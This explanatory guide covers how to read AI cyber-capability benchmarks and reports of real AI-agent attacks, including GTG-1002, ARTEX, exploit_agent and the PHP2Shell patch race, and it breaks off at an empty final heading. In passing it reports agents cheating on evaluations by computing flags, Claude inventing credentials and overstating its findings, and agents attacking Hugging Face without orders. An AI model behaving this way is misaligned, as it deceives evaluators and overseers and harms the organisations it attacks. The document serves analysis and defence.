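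The best of the six systems tested was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex framework. Averaged over three attempts, it found and exploited 16.1% of the web flaws and succeeded at 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded raises the figures to 28.2% and 43.9%. These higher figures are a better guide to what an attacker who can easily retry could achieve.

The systems performed inconsistently from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different web flaws over its three attempts, but only 17 of them in more than one attempt. On one machine, it failed with a ready-made exploit in one attempt and got in with an exploit it wrote itself in another. The best agents took over nearly everything in some networks but never got past the entry point in others, which is direct evidence against generalising from a single range.

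Liu and colleagues also looked at why agents failed. On the web applications, the agents mostly stayed near the front page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two actions, such as clicks, from the start, but only 11% of those six actions away. Inside the networks, the agents wasted effort on decoys. In one case they broke into a company's internal wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the passwords they needed to go further. A framework built specially for security testing failed at the same tasks. An experienced human intruder would know to read the wiki, so this failure looks like poor judgement, which better models could overcome quite suddenly.

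Some of the networks had honeypots, which are fake systems set up to catch intruders, and others had antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could alter the file and get back in. But the agents kept triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. An organisation would have had a fair chance against them if it read its alerts, but would have done badly if it relied on blocking known malicious files.

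The modest scores partly reflect strict limits. Each task ended after two hours, and network tasks also ended if they reached 500 steps. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took more than twenty times as long, so its successes would have counted as failures under the same limits. The test also leaves out phishing, cloud accounts and attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage their users and computers. AgentCyberRange is useful for comparing models under equal conditions and seeing how they fail, but its percentages don't show the most a patient attacker could achieve.

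### Why one model gets several scores

Differences in computing budget explain many of the differences between published scores, and differences in the help a model received explain many of the others. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports an experiment in which a model succeeded with all nine software bugs when it had help and with none when it worked alone. Because the sample is small, these results are compatible with a true success rate as low as 66% with help and as high as 34% without it. The help clearly mattered for bugs like these, but the experiment can't show how much it would matter for other kinds of bugs or for a whole network.

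Help matters so much because a model searching a large program can look in the wrong place, lose track of what it has already tried, or follow a false lead. An agent framework can keep notes for the model and test its exploit, and a person can tell it which part of the program is worth reading. AgentCyberRange measures the effect of similar help by adding hints. When the testers named the web pages that had flaws, success rates rose by as much as 22 percentage points. With the fullest hints, GPT-5.5's score on web flaws doubled to 33.0%. Adding the type of flaw helped less, which suggests that finding the right page was a large part of the difficulty.

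In the nine-bug experiment, the assisted score is a better guide to what an expert could do with the model against one valuable target. For an attack on thousands of organisations, the unaided score is the better guide if a person has to provide the help, because that person's time would limit the number of targets. If software can give the same help, the assisted score is the better guide for both kinds of attack, and a developer who tests the model only without help will underestimate what attackers could do with it.

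Testers may also use different systems under the same model name. Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones, for example, rose from 3 to 6 with no change of name. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, even when they are better overall. Testers usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to see what it can do, so an ordinary customer would get less out of it than the testers did.

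A score can also be too high because the model cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could calculate the flags without solving the tasks, so a test that only counted flags would have passed them. AgentCyberRange makes cheating harder by checking the target system for signs that the attack worked.

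### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model qualifies if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

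The Zero Energy result, published three months after the rating, fits the second description fairly well. GPT-6 Astra received a goal but no instructions, and devised new techniques to get through a hardened network. The first description is harder to reconcile with Irregular's tests, in which the model left most of the Medium and Hard challenges unsolved. A model can be rated "Critical" for meeting either description, so the rating doesn't imply that it meets both.

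OpenAI wrote the definition and applied it to its own model, so the rating isn't comparable with other developers' levels. The company uses the rating mainly to decide what precautions it must take. The rating describes what the model could do without safeguards, which is more than the public version will do for most users. Neither description mentions how many organisations a model could attack at once, so a model can be Critical in OpenAI's sense even if only the weak claim about very large attacks is true.

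### How far open-weight models lag

Safeguards protect people only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the time open models take to catch up with closed ones indicates how long defenders have before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as closed models from February 2026. On the ranges it was level with a model from November 2025, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation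 (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2's overall abilities, not just hacking, and found it similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

Open models can also be much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far on The Last Ones than the other two, but an attacker who can tolerate failures may still prefer it for its price. On narrow tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

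AISI measured this lag against closed models from before the large jumps of April 2026, and warned that it doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, provided the first evidence on that question. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, while the best US models averaged 28.5.

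Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Open models therefore lag by about three months when measured by the first completed range, and by five months when measured by average progress through it. The lag for finished exploits is unknown, because no open model in the assessment had caught up. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tests.

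The shorter figures probably apply to criminals who attack poorly maintained networks through known flaws. Defenders worried about a stream of new zero-days from open models seem to have more time, though the assessment was preliminary and tested Kimi K3's exploit-writing on a single program.

### Questions to put to a published score

- Did the model have to find the flaw itself, or did the testers supply it or plant a route?
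- Where did the attack start, and what counted as success?
- How many attempts did the model make, on how many different networks, and did the testers leave out refused or unfinished runs?
- How many tokens and hours could it use, and was its score still rising at the limit?
- What help did it get from hints, an agent framework or a person?
- Which version did they test, were its safeguards on, and who can use it in that form?
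- Was anyone trying to detect and stop the attack, and did raising an alarm cost the model anything?
- How did the testers check that it hadn't cheated?

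## Reading reports of real attacks that used AI agents

Reports by security companies, AI developers and police are the main evidence of what attackers have done with AI models. Unlike capability tests, which run on networks that testers built, these reports concern real victims. However, their publishers choose what to disclose, and outsiders can rarely repeat the investigations. Accounts of the same attack can also differ widely. One article on a Chinese group's October 2026 campaign reports nine organisations with confirmed intruder activity, while another reports about 140 breached targets.

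### Six questions for grading a report

- Who saw the evidence, and which part of the attack could they see?
- What did the AI do?
- What did people do?
- How many victims has anyone confirmed, and what happened to them?
- Can outsiders check the account?
- What does the publisher gain from it?

Hardly anyone sees a whole attack. An AI developer can read the attacker's instructions to its model and the model's replies, but it sees the victim's network only through those messages. A security company that works for the victim sees the network, but often has to infer whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent issued the commands. Someone who finds the attacker's server can examine the tools and logs on it, though the logs may include successes that an agent made up. Journalists mostly work from one of these accounts, so ten articles about an attack may have a single source.

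The number of victims depends on what counts as a victim. Suppose attackers scan 1,000 companies, try to log in to 400, get into 60 and steal data from 8. Any of these numbers could appear in a headline as the number of companies "hit". The 1,000 scans are relevant to how many targets agents can handle, but only the 8 thefts are evidence of serious harm.

Nearly everyone who publishes these reports sells security products or AI models, so excluding them would leave almost nothing to read. It works better to identify the claims a publisher has a commercial reason to exaggerate, and to give more weight to claims that embarrass the publisher.

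Some claims in a report may be much better supported than others, so each claim needs its own grade. Here, the evidence for a claim is strong if at least two organisations with separate access to the evidence agree, and moderate if one organisation examined the logs, server or network directly. It is weak if the claim depends on indirect signs or the publisher has given no basis for it.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

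In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that someone was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. If that means four to six, the group broke into about 13% to 20% of its targets.

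Claude explored the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. They also decided when to move from exploring to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. Because people made these decisions, the campaign was AI-orchestrated rather than autonomous, although Anthropic often uses "autonomous" for Claude's part in it.

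Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, is an estimate based on the pace, volume and pattern of its activity. The report does not define a unit of work, so the percentage is hard to compare with figures for other attacks. Two worked examples are more informative. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes on review. At those ratios, one person could supervise roughly 20 to 30 intrusions at once if the reviews never overlapped.

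The real number was probably lower because Claude invented some results. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The admission is credible because it makes the company's product look worse. It is also a reason to distrust any victim count based on agents' own reports.

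At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. This is easy to misquote as "thousands per second", which is about a thousand times faster than the report supports. Anthropic argues that the pace proves the model was working by itself. The pace does show that nobody approved each request, but it is weaker evidence of how much judgement the model exercised, since a simple password-guessing script can run far faster.

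Readers can check very little of this. The report names no victims and gives none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other companies search their own logs for the same intruders. Those traces might have been of limited use anyway, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. The report also doesn't explain why Anthropic thinks the group works for the Chinese state. Anthropic did notify affected organisations and the authorities, so some people outside the company know more than it published.

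Anthropic has since argued that the attack was new despite that reliance, because the attackers built software around the model that linked the stages of the attack. Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, even though the attackers did not use an unusual number of techniques.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, sees attacks from the victims' side. In March 2026 it wrote that it did not see 2025 as the year AI began to cause breaches directly, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. This view is compatible with a handful of break-ins, but it suggests that GTG-1002 was unusual for its time.

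Anthropic benefits if readers believe Claude is very capable, and its report ends by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. But the report also admits that spies used Anthropic's product for serious crimes. Anthropic read the attackers' exchanges with Claude directly, so the evidence for what Claude did is moderate. The evidence for the handful of break-ins is also moderate. For an outside reader, the evidence that the Chinese state was responsible is weak.

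### A zero-day exploit that AI probably wrote

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes an exploit that criminals were planning to use against many organisations at once. It used a flaw unknown to the software's maker to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool. The attacker had to have a valid password already, so the criminals would still have needed one for each victim.

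Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It did not think the model was its own, Gemini. Its evidence was mostly the style of the code, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. That is good evidence that AI wrote the program, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google thought AI had also helped to find the flaw because it was a logic error, which models are good at detecting and ordinary scanning tools tend to miss. People find such errors too, so this only makes it plausible that AI helped with the discovery.

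No victims are known. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, but the headline of The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* adds, "It stopped the attack before it started." According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' errors had probably interfered with their use of the exploit. If so, the case is partly evidence that turning an exploit into a successful attack is hard, even with AI's help.

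The same Google report mentions a suspected Chinese group that used agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. It describes how one agent switched between tools but doesn't state whether the group breached either target, so the case is evidence about the attackers' methods and doesn't add to the count of victims.

### What was on the exploit_agent server

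The exploit_agent framework turned new patches into exploits and launched them with no person involved. Google announced it on 16 November, after finding it on a server the operator had left open to the internet.

The server is good evidence of what the operator built. Google could examine the framework, its connections to several AI models, and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access after a break-in. The settings include a note, quoted by ETV Bharat, that an AI access key was for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may still have been testing the system.

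There is much less evidence of what exploit_agent did to anyone. The server held data stolen from victims, and its records suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out, Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had attacked, or establish that any of the framework's exploits had led to the theft. The operator could have stolen the data with the password-guessing scripts or by hand. Victims' logs could settle this if they showed that the theft followed directly from an exploit the framework had launched.

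Google found the framework's analysis of a widely used website plug-in, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* warns against counting every site with the plug-in as a victim, because the analysis proves only that the framework had examined the code. The article also warns that the Russian comments in the settings aren't reliable evidence of the operator's origin.

Google's statements about autonomy seem to conflict. It declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google researcher Rohit Nambiar saw no evidence yet of hacking with no human involvement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expected sophisticated attacks of this kind in three to six months, between mid-February and mid-May 2027. Nambiar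 was discussing a different campaign, but the statements are also compatible if the first refers to part of an attack and the others to all of it. The exploit_agent framework went from the patch to the exploit by itself, but it is unknown whether it also did the work inside victims' networks, so the attacks may not have been fully autonomous.

Press reports can also make AI's role sound more certain than it is. In August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, in a campaign against hundreds of organisations. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that they used AI-assisted methods to build and test their exploits. Cybersecurity360 writes only that they may have done so.

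Google also has a commercial interest, since it promoted its own AI product for finding and fixing flaws alongside the November report. That is a reason to be cautious about the phrase "era of autonomous attacks", but it gives little reason to doubt Google's fairly detailed description of what was on the server.

### The FBI's alert about ARTEX

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) warns that attackers have used ARTEX against organisations in ten sectors: financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. The list shows that the attackers' interests are broad, but it doesn't measure harm, because an attempt against one law firm would put law on it.

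The FBI sells no security products, and its alert includes technical traces that organisations can look for in their own logs. But its main figures come from other organisations' published reports. The alert cites the same source for its two best-known figures, intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours and 2,250 affected customer environments at ConnectWise, both of which Microsoft had published on 21 October. The alert therefore doesn't independently confirm Microsoft's figures.

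#### How many ConnectWise customers did the attackers enter?

The alert's phrase "enabled access" might mean only that the stolen credentials could have opened the 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, which could see the sign-ins, wrote that the attackers had attempted to sign in to that many, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's researchers as writing that the attackers used ARTEX to "reach" the tenants. The FBI also used the more cautious wording, "attempted authentication", in a statement quoted in Yeni Safak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks*.

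The number of successful sign-ins is lower but still large. The security firm Huntress's figure of 162 compromised customers was an early count from 16 October. A day later, Huntress had found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, and the attackers had signed in successfully to more than 300 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. That is at least 13% of the 2,250, roughly double the share in the early count. If the success rate in Huntress's data held for all 2,250, the attackers would have entered about 700, but nobody has confirmed that many.

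Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that the intruders stole data, though it saw them change accounts and credentials in some tenants. ConnectWise found no sign that the intruders had compromised its customers' backups. The clearest harm was lost service. ConnectWise shut down three cloud services as a precaution, and on 25 October it was still testing before it let customers reconnect, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*.

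Many reports also give a figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, which seems to come from a different part of the campaign. Microsoft put it in the same sentence as the 2,250 tenants, but its detailed account gives 2,900 failures per minute as the peak of an attempt to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. That attempt produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes. The attackers made more than 200 sign-ins with the stolen ConnectWise credentials in under four minutes, or a little over 50 per minute.

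#### How much of the attack did AI do?

The title of Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) gives AI much of the credit, but the summary makes the weaker claim that the attackers used ARTEX "to accelerate" the compromise. The difference matters because the attackers could not have entered so many customers' systems this way without stolen ConnectWise credentials, and nobody has explained publicly how they stole them. They may or may not have needed AI for the theft.

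The attackers may not have needed AI to reach so many customers either. They went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which Tom's Hardware reports as a sign of "a script working from a target list". An ordinary program can do that. As with NotPetya, the attack spread so widely mainly because many organisations trusted the same supplier.

AI probably helped the attackers most once they were inside. Nicholas Butts, Microsoft's director of AI and cybersecurity policy, told NDTV that attackers in general still get in by easy, reliable routes and then use AI to work faster and on a larger scale. The evidence that attackers entered hundreds of ConnectWise customers' systems is strong because Microsoft and Huntress had separate data, but the evidence for what the agents did there is moderate and comes mainly from Microsoft.

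#### Three hours, fifteen minutes or two days

Google's findings, reported in @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, are a better guide to ARTEX's usual speed than the FBI's fastest cases. In a campaign that overlaps with the one Microsoft described, the attackers normally took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes at their fastest. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) mentions an agent that went from searching public code for secrets to taking data in five minutes. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a much longer intrusion, which compromised about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it.

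These times have different start and end points, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also come from attacks that made some progress. Google saw others fail because the compromised account lacked the necessary permissions, or because security software stopped the agents from moving further. In one case, agents working towards the same goal seem to have overwritten each other's work. In another, the attackers used a company's own notification system to send a test message to more than 1,300 staff, which was likely to draw attention.

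#### Other attacks with ARTEX

The clearest confirmed harm to individuals was in South Korea, where attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. CrowdStrike investigated and thought one person in China was probably responsible and had allegedly used ARTEX with Claude Code. IBTimes Australia reported that the institutions had not required a second proof of identity at login. The case supports the FBI's claim that ARTEX lets very small groups do serious damage, though ordinary precautions might have prevented much of the harm in this case.

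CrowdStrike also investigated the campaign with the disputed number of victims, which it attributes to a Chinese group it calls VAPOR PANDA. From 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, including foreign ministries and defence companies. iTnews reports that CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the attackers after they broke into nine of them. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that about 140 were breached in 11 days. Both might be true if the attackers got into 140 and did further work in nine, but neither article explains the difference, so nine is the safer figure. A person directed the agents in Mandarin throughout. ARTEX's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion, which suggests that getting deep into one organisation can require far more computing than a scan.

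Amazon observed such agents by running decoy servers that imitate AI services. Between 3 October and 5 November, attackers' agents connected to these servers and sent records of their own campaigns. One group was stealing access to AI models and using it to run agents that stole more access. The records are direct evidence of what the agents were doing, but an agent's account of its own work may exaggerate its successes. Amazon had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers had links to China.

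The number of ARTEX installations is much weaker evidence. Researchers found more than 1,600 control panels exposed to the internet in early November, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports more than 130 variants of the software. But ARTEX is also a tool for authorised security tests, and the Chinese security company ThreatBook now sells a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks. Some panels may therefore belong to legitimate users, but an attacker can also run many campaigns from one panel.

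Readers may also credit AI with a group's older attacks. In November, Microsoft named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, which is known for breaking into at least eight US telecommunications companies. The White House confirmed those break-ins in December 2024, a year and a half before the developer released ARTEX, so the group's spies were skilled enough to carry them out without it.

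### Forty-four agents and 37 group codes

The security company TrendAI investigated an operation in which 44 AI agents had roles ranging from finding targets to stealing data and writing reports. According to NDTV, the operation checked at least 19 organisations, including at least 16 in Japan, for weaknesses in October 2026. It produced a report on each organisation in the same format, with a separate log of evidence, which TrendAI considers a sign of an organised, automated process.

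This is moderate evidence that the checks took place, but no evidence that the attackers broke into any of the 19. TrendAI published the case together with two others. In one of those, which involved the theft of commercial records, Windows credentials and email data, a person used a language model to plan faster and develop tools. TrendAI has not established that the same people were behind the cases, so it would be a mistake to combine them and conclude that 44 agents robbed Japanese companies. The number of agents is also a poor measure of an attack's size, because an operator can divide the same work among 4 agents or 44. The number of organisations the system gets into is a better measure of what matters to victims.

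Counts of attackers raise a similar problem. Malpedia, an online reference library on malicious software, lists Anthropic's later report, *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, under 37 codes of the kind that Anthropic gives to the groups it tracks. It lists the GTG-1002 report under one. The GTG-1002 report covered a single campaign, so the difference is not evidence that attacks grew 37-fold. The codes also don't show whether a group succeeded, and an AI developer that looks harder for misuse will find more of it even if attackers do nothing new.

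### Outages that looked like attacks

In mid-November 2026, a Microsoft outage disrupted email and other services, US air travel stopped, and a software problem at JPMorgan Chase disrupted some banking services. The FBI's alert and Google's report on exploit_agent came out around the same time. Three important services failing within days of each other looks much like the strong claim coming true.

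On 17 November, the top US homeland security official said the outages were not connected to cyberattacks and blamed old computer systems that needed upgrading. Officials had also blamed rushed software updates for the Microsoft and air traffic failures, according to Antena 3. Both explanations could be true, since updates often go wrong on old systems, but the official accounts leave the exact causes unclear.

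Black Engineer begins its article on AI-driven attacks by noting that Microsoft reported the ARTEX campaign a few weeks before the company's global outage. It then quotes a commentator's remark that nobody knows who is behind "it all" and that the same AI tool appears every time. A reader could easily take "it all" to include the outage, though the article doesn't claim that the campaign caused it.

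Nobody has published evidence of an intruder in any of the three organisations, or of anything an AI agent did there. An official denial is not conclusive, because a government may want to prevent panic and investigators sometimes find intruders later. But large systems often fail without an attacker, as they did after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. Anyone who blames an attack should be able to point to a trace of one, such as a hijacked account or malicious software. Until someone does, the outages are useful for estimating how much harm losing several services at once would do, but they are not evidence that AI agents can cause such a loss.

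### The cases compared

The table runs roughly from the least AI involvement to the most. It includes the card thefts that Gambit traced and the attack on Hugging Face for comparison.

| Case | AI's part | Confirmed harm | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages of November 2026 | None known | Disrupted email, flights and banking, with no known attacker | Moderate: officials ruled out an attack but published little detail |
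| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Assisted: AI probably wrote the code and may have found the flaw | None known | Weak to moderate: Google inferred AI's part mainly from the code's style |
| ConnectWise customers | Orchestrated in part; AI's role in stealing the credentials is unknown | More than 300 customer environments entered; services offline for days | Strong for the entries, moderate for AI's part |
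| South Korean financial institutions | Agents did an unknown share of the work, probably for one person | Personal information of about 67,000 people stolen | Moderate: CrowdStrike investigated, and the FBI cites published reports |
| VAPOR PANDA | Orchestrated, with a person giving instructions | Intruder activity at nine organisations | Moderate: CrowdStrike's findings, with a conflicting press figure of about 140 |
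| TrendAI's 44 agents | Automated checks for weaknesses; the human role is unclear | None shown at the 19 or more organisations checked | Moderate for the checks |
| GTG-1002 | Orchestrated: AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | Moderate: Anthropic saw the model's activity, but outsiders can check little |
| Gambit's card thefts | Orchestrated: agents scanned and broke in under one operator's direction | At least 27 companies entered; more than 600,000 card records stolen | Moderate: Gambit confirmed part of it from stolen data and live websites |
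| exploit_agent | Autonomous from patch to exploit; unknown after that | Stolen data on the server, with no number of victims and no proven link to the framework | Moderate for what the operator built, weak for what it did to victims |
| Hugging Face | Autonomous: about 700 agents attacked without orders | One company breached | Strong: OpenAI and outside investigators examined the records |

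## Working out whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI

Every security patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can study it while customers are still installing it. The operator of exploit_agent had automated this kind of analysis. AI can speed up both repairs and attacks, so the balance depends on which stages it speeds up between the discovery of a flaw and the last customer installing the fix.

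### The PHP flaws, from discovery to installation

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, went through every stage in 2026. The flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, let an attacker take over a web server in some setups without logging in. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*, a PHP developer had noticed signs of one of them in 2024 while fixing problems found in a security audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, and the proposed fixes could have broken existing programs, so the work stalled.

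AI made a large difference in finding the PHP attack. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack that it had developed with AI tools and its own expertise. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and a third company, Wiz, reported another way to exploit it two weeks later. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes a Wiz researcher who told WIRED that the flaw had gone unrepaired because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". People still contributed a good deal. A person at Calif decided where to look, according to the consultant Daniel Card in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

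The repair took another ten weeks. AI helped check the reports and reproduce the attacks, but people assessed each report and decided what to change.

The PHP project had planned the release for 22 October and had given the fix in advance to the companies that package PHP, so that they would have updates ready, but the release went badly. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the timeline. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to spread on social media, and Calif accidentally published a video of the attack working. The project brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but the security company Chainguard published repaired software at 07:41 that morning. AI is especially useful to attackers once they have a fix to study, and they had more than six hours to study this one before most users could get it.

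Then everyone had to install the fix. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026) quotes a post by the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company, which saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions within a day. People whose sites were on shared hosting had to wait for their provider to install the fix. An AI agent can test and install updates, but it can't make a hosting company act sooner. Some people who had installed the fix couldn't easily confirm it, because PHP's version numbers were unreliable.

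### The arithmetic of the patch window

The patch window is the time between the release of a fix and its installation. If customers patch a constant share of the remaining systems each day, a simple formula gives the share that an attacker will find exposed:

share still exposed = 0.5^(days since the fix ÷ days customers take to patch half of what remains)

| Customers patch half of what remains every | Attack after 1 day | Attack after 4 days | Attack after 30 days |
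|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 99% exposed | 95% | 71% |
| 14 days | 95% | 82% | 23% |
| 1 day | 50% | 6% | almost none |

Suppose an attacker used to need 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit and now needs one. If customers patch half of their remaining vulnerable systems every 14 days, the share still exposed when the exploit is ready rises from 23% to 95%. If they patch half every day, the share is still 50%. This share depends only on the ratio of the attacker's time to the customers' time, so customers would also have to become 30 times faster to return to 23%, patching half of their remaining systems every 11 hours.

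The column for four days matches two real cases. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups joined them within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The campaign against users of the print program PaperCut also came four days after the flaws became known, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that researchers had used AI to make working exploits for PaperCut within a day. So the attackers may have spent the other three days on other work, such as choosing targets, and could get faster still.

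The formula underestimates how many systems are exposed, because some never get a patch. If 20% never do, the attack after 30 days finds 38% exposed instead of 23%, and the share can't fall below 20% however quickly the other customers patch. Neglect was common among PHP installations, nearly 73% of which ran versions whose official support had ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Many of these could still be patched, because Linux distributors often add fixes to old versions and the PHP project released minimal fixes for three unsupported versions.

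The published figures are not enough to calculate how fast PHP users patched. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* puts the number of exposed machines at two million to more than five million, depending on who is counting. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* cites a count of more than 34.4 million vulnerable installations two days after the fix. Both could be right because one machine can host many installations, but neither source gives a patching rate.

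### Why attackers may gain first

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, concluded that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They found that AI was already helping defenders spot threats, but that few defenders used it to prioritize or fix flaws. Their survey of attacks is out of date, since in early 2025 most AI attacks on software had happened only in research, but their reasons for expecting an imbalance are less dated.

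One reason is that a failure does more harm to defenders than to attackers. Suppose an AI tool writes both exploits and patches, and 5% of each fail. The attacker discards the bad exploits and tries again. A company that installs 40 patches a month would have about two failures a month in its own systems, so it has to test every patch first, which takes time the attacker doesn't spend. This is why the PHP team's caution in 2024 was reasonable, even though it left the flaw in place for two more years.

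Attackers' failed exploits can also take up defenders' time. Help Net Security reported that after the PHP release, security staff had to check hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work. If there were 300 and each took half an hour to rule out, that would be 150 hours of skilled work in the week when staff had the least time to spare. False reports of flaws have a similar effect. Since July 2026 the PHP security team had published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The foundation behind PHP has one full-time employee, its executive director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

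Defenders also don't know which flaws to repair first, because attackers choose which ones to use. In August 2026 software makers and researchers disclosed 10,740 flaws, about twice as many as in January. Google's analysts saw attackers use about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during the year. At that rate, attackers would use about 25 of August's flaws.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, attackers must have good enough models, which is likely because open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading ones. Second, the difficulty of making exploits must have been holding attackers back, which is doubtful for criminals who can get in by phishing. Third, customers must keep installing fixes at about their current speed. A government or company that gets customers to install fixes faster weakens the argument without restricting anyone's model.

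### Why defenders may gain in the end

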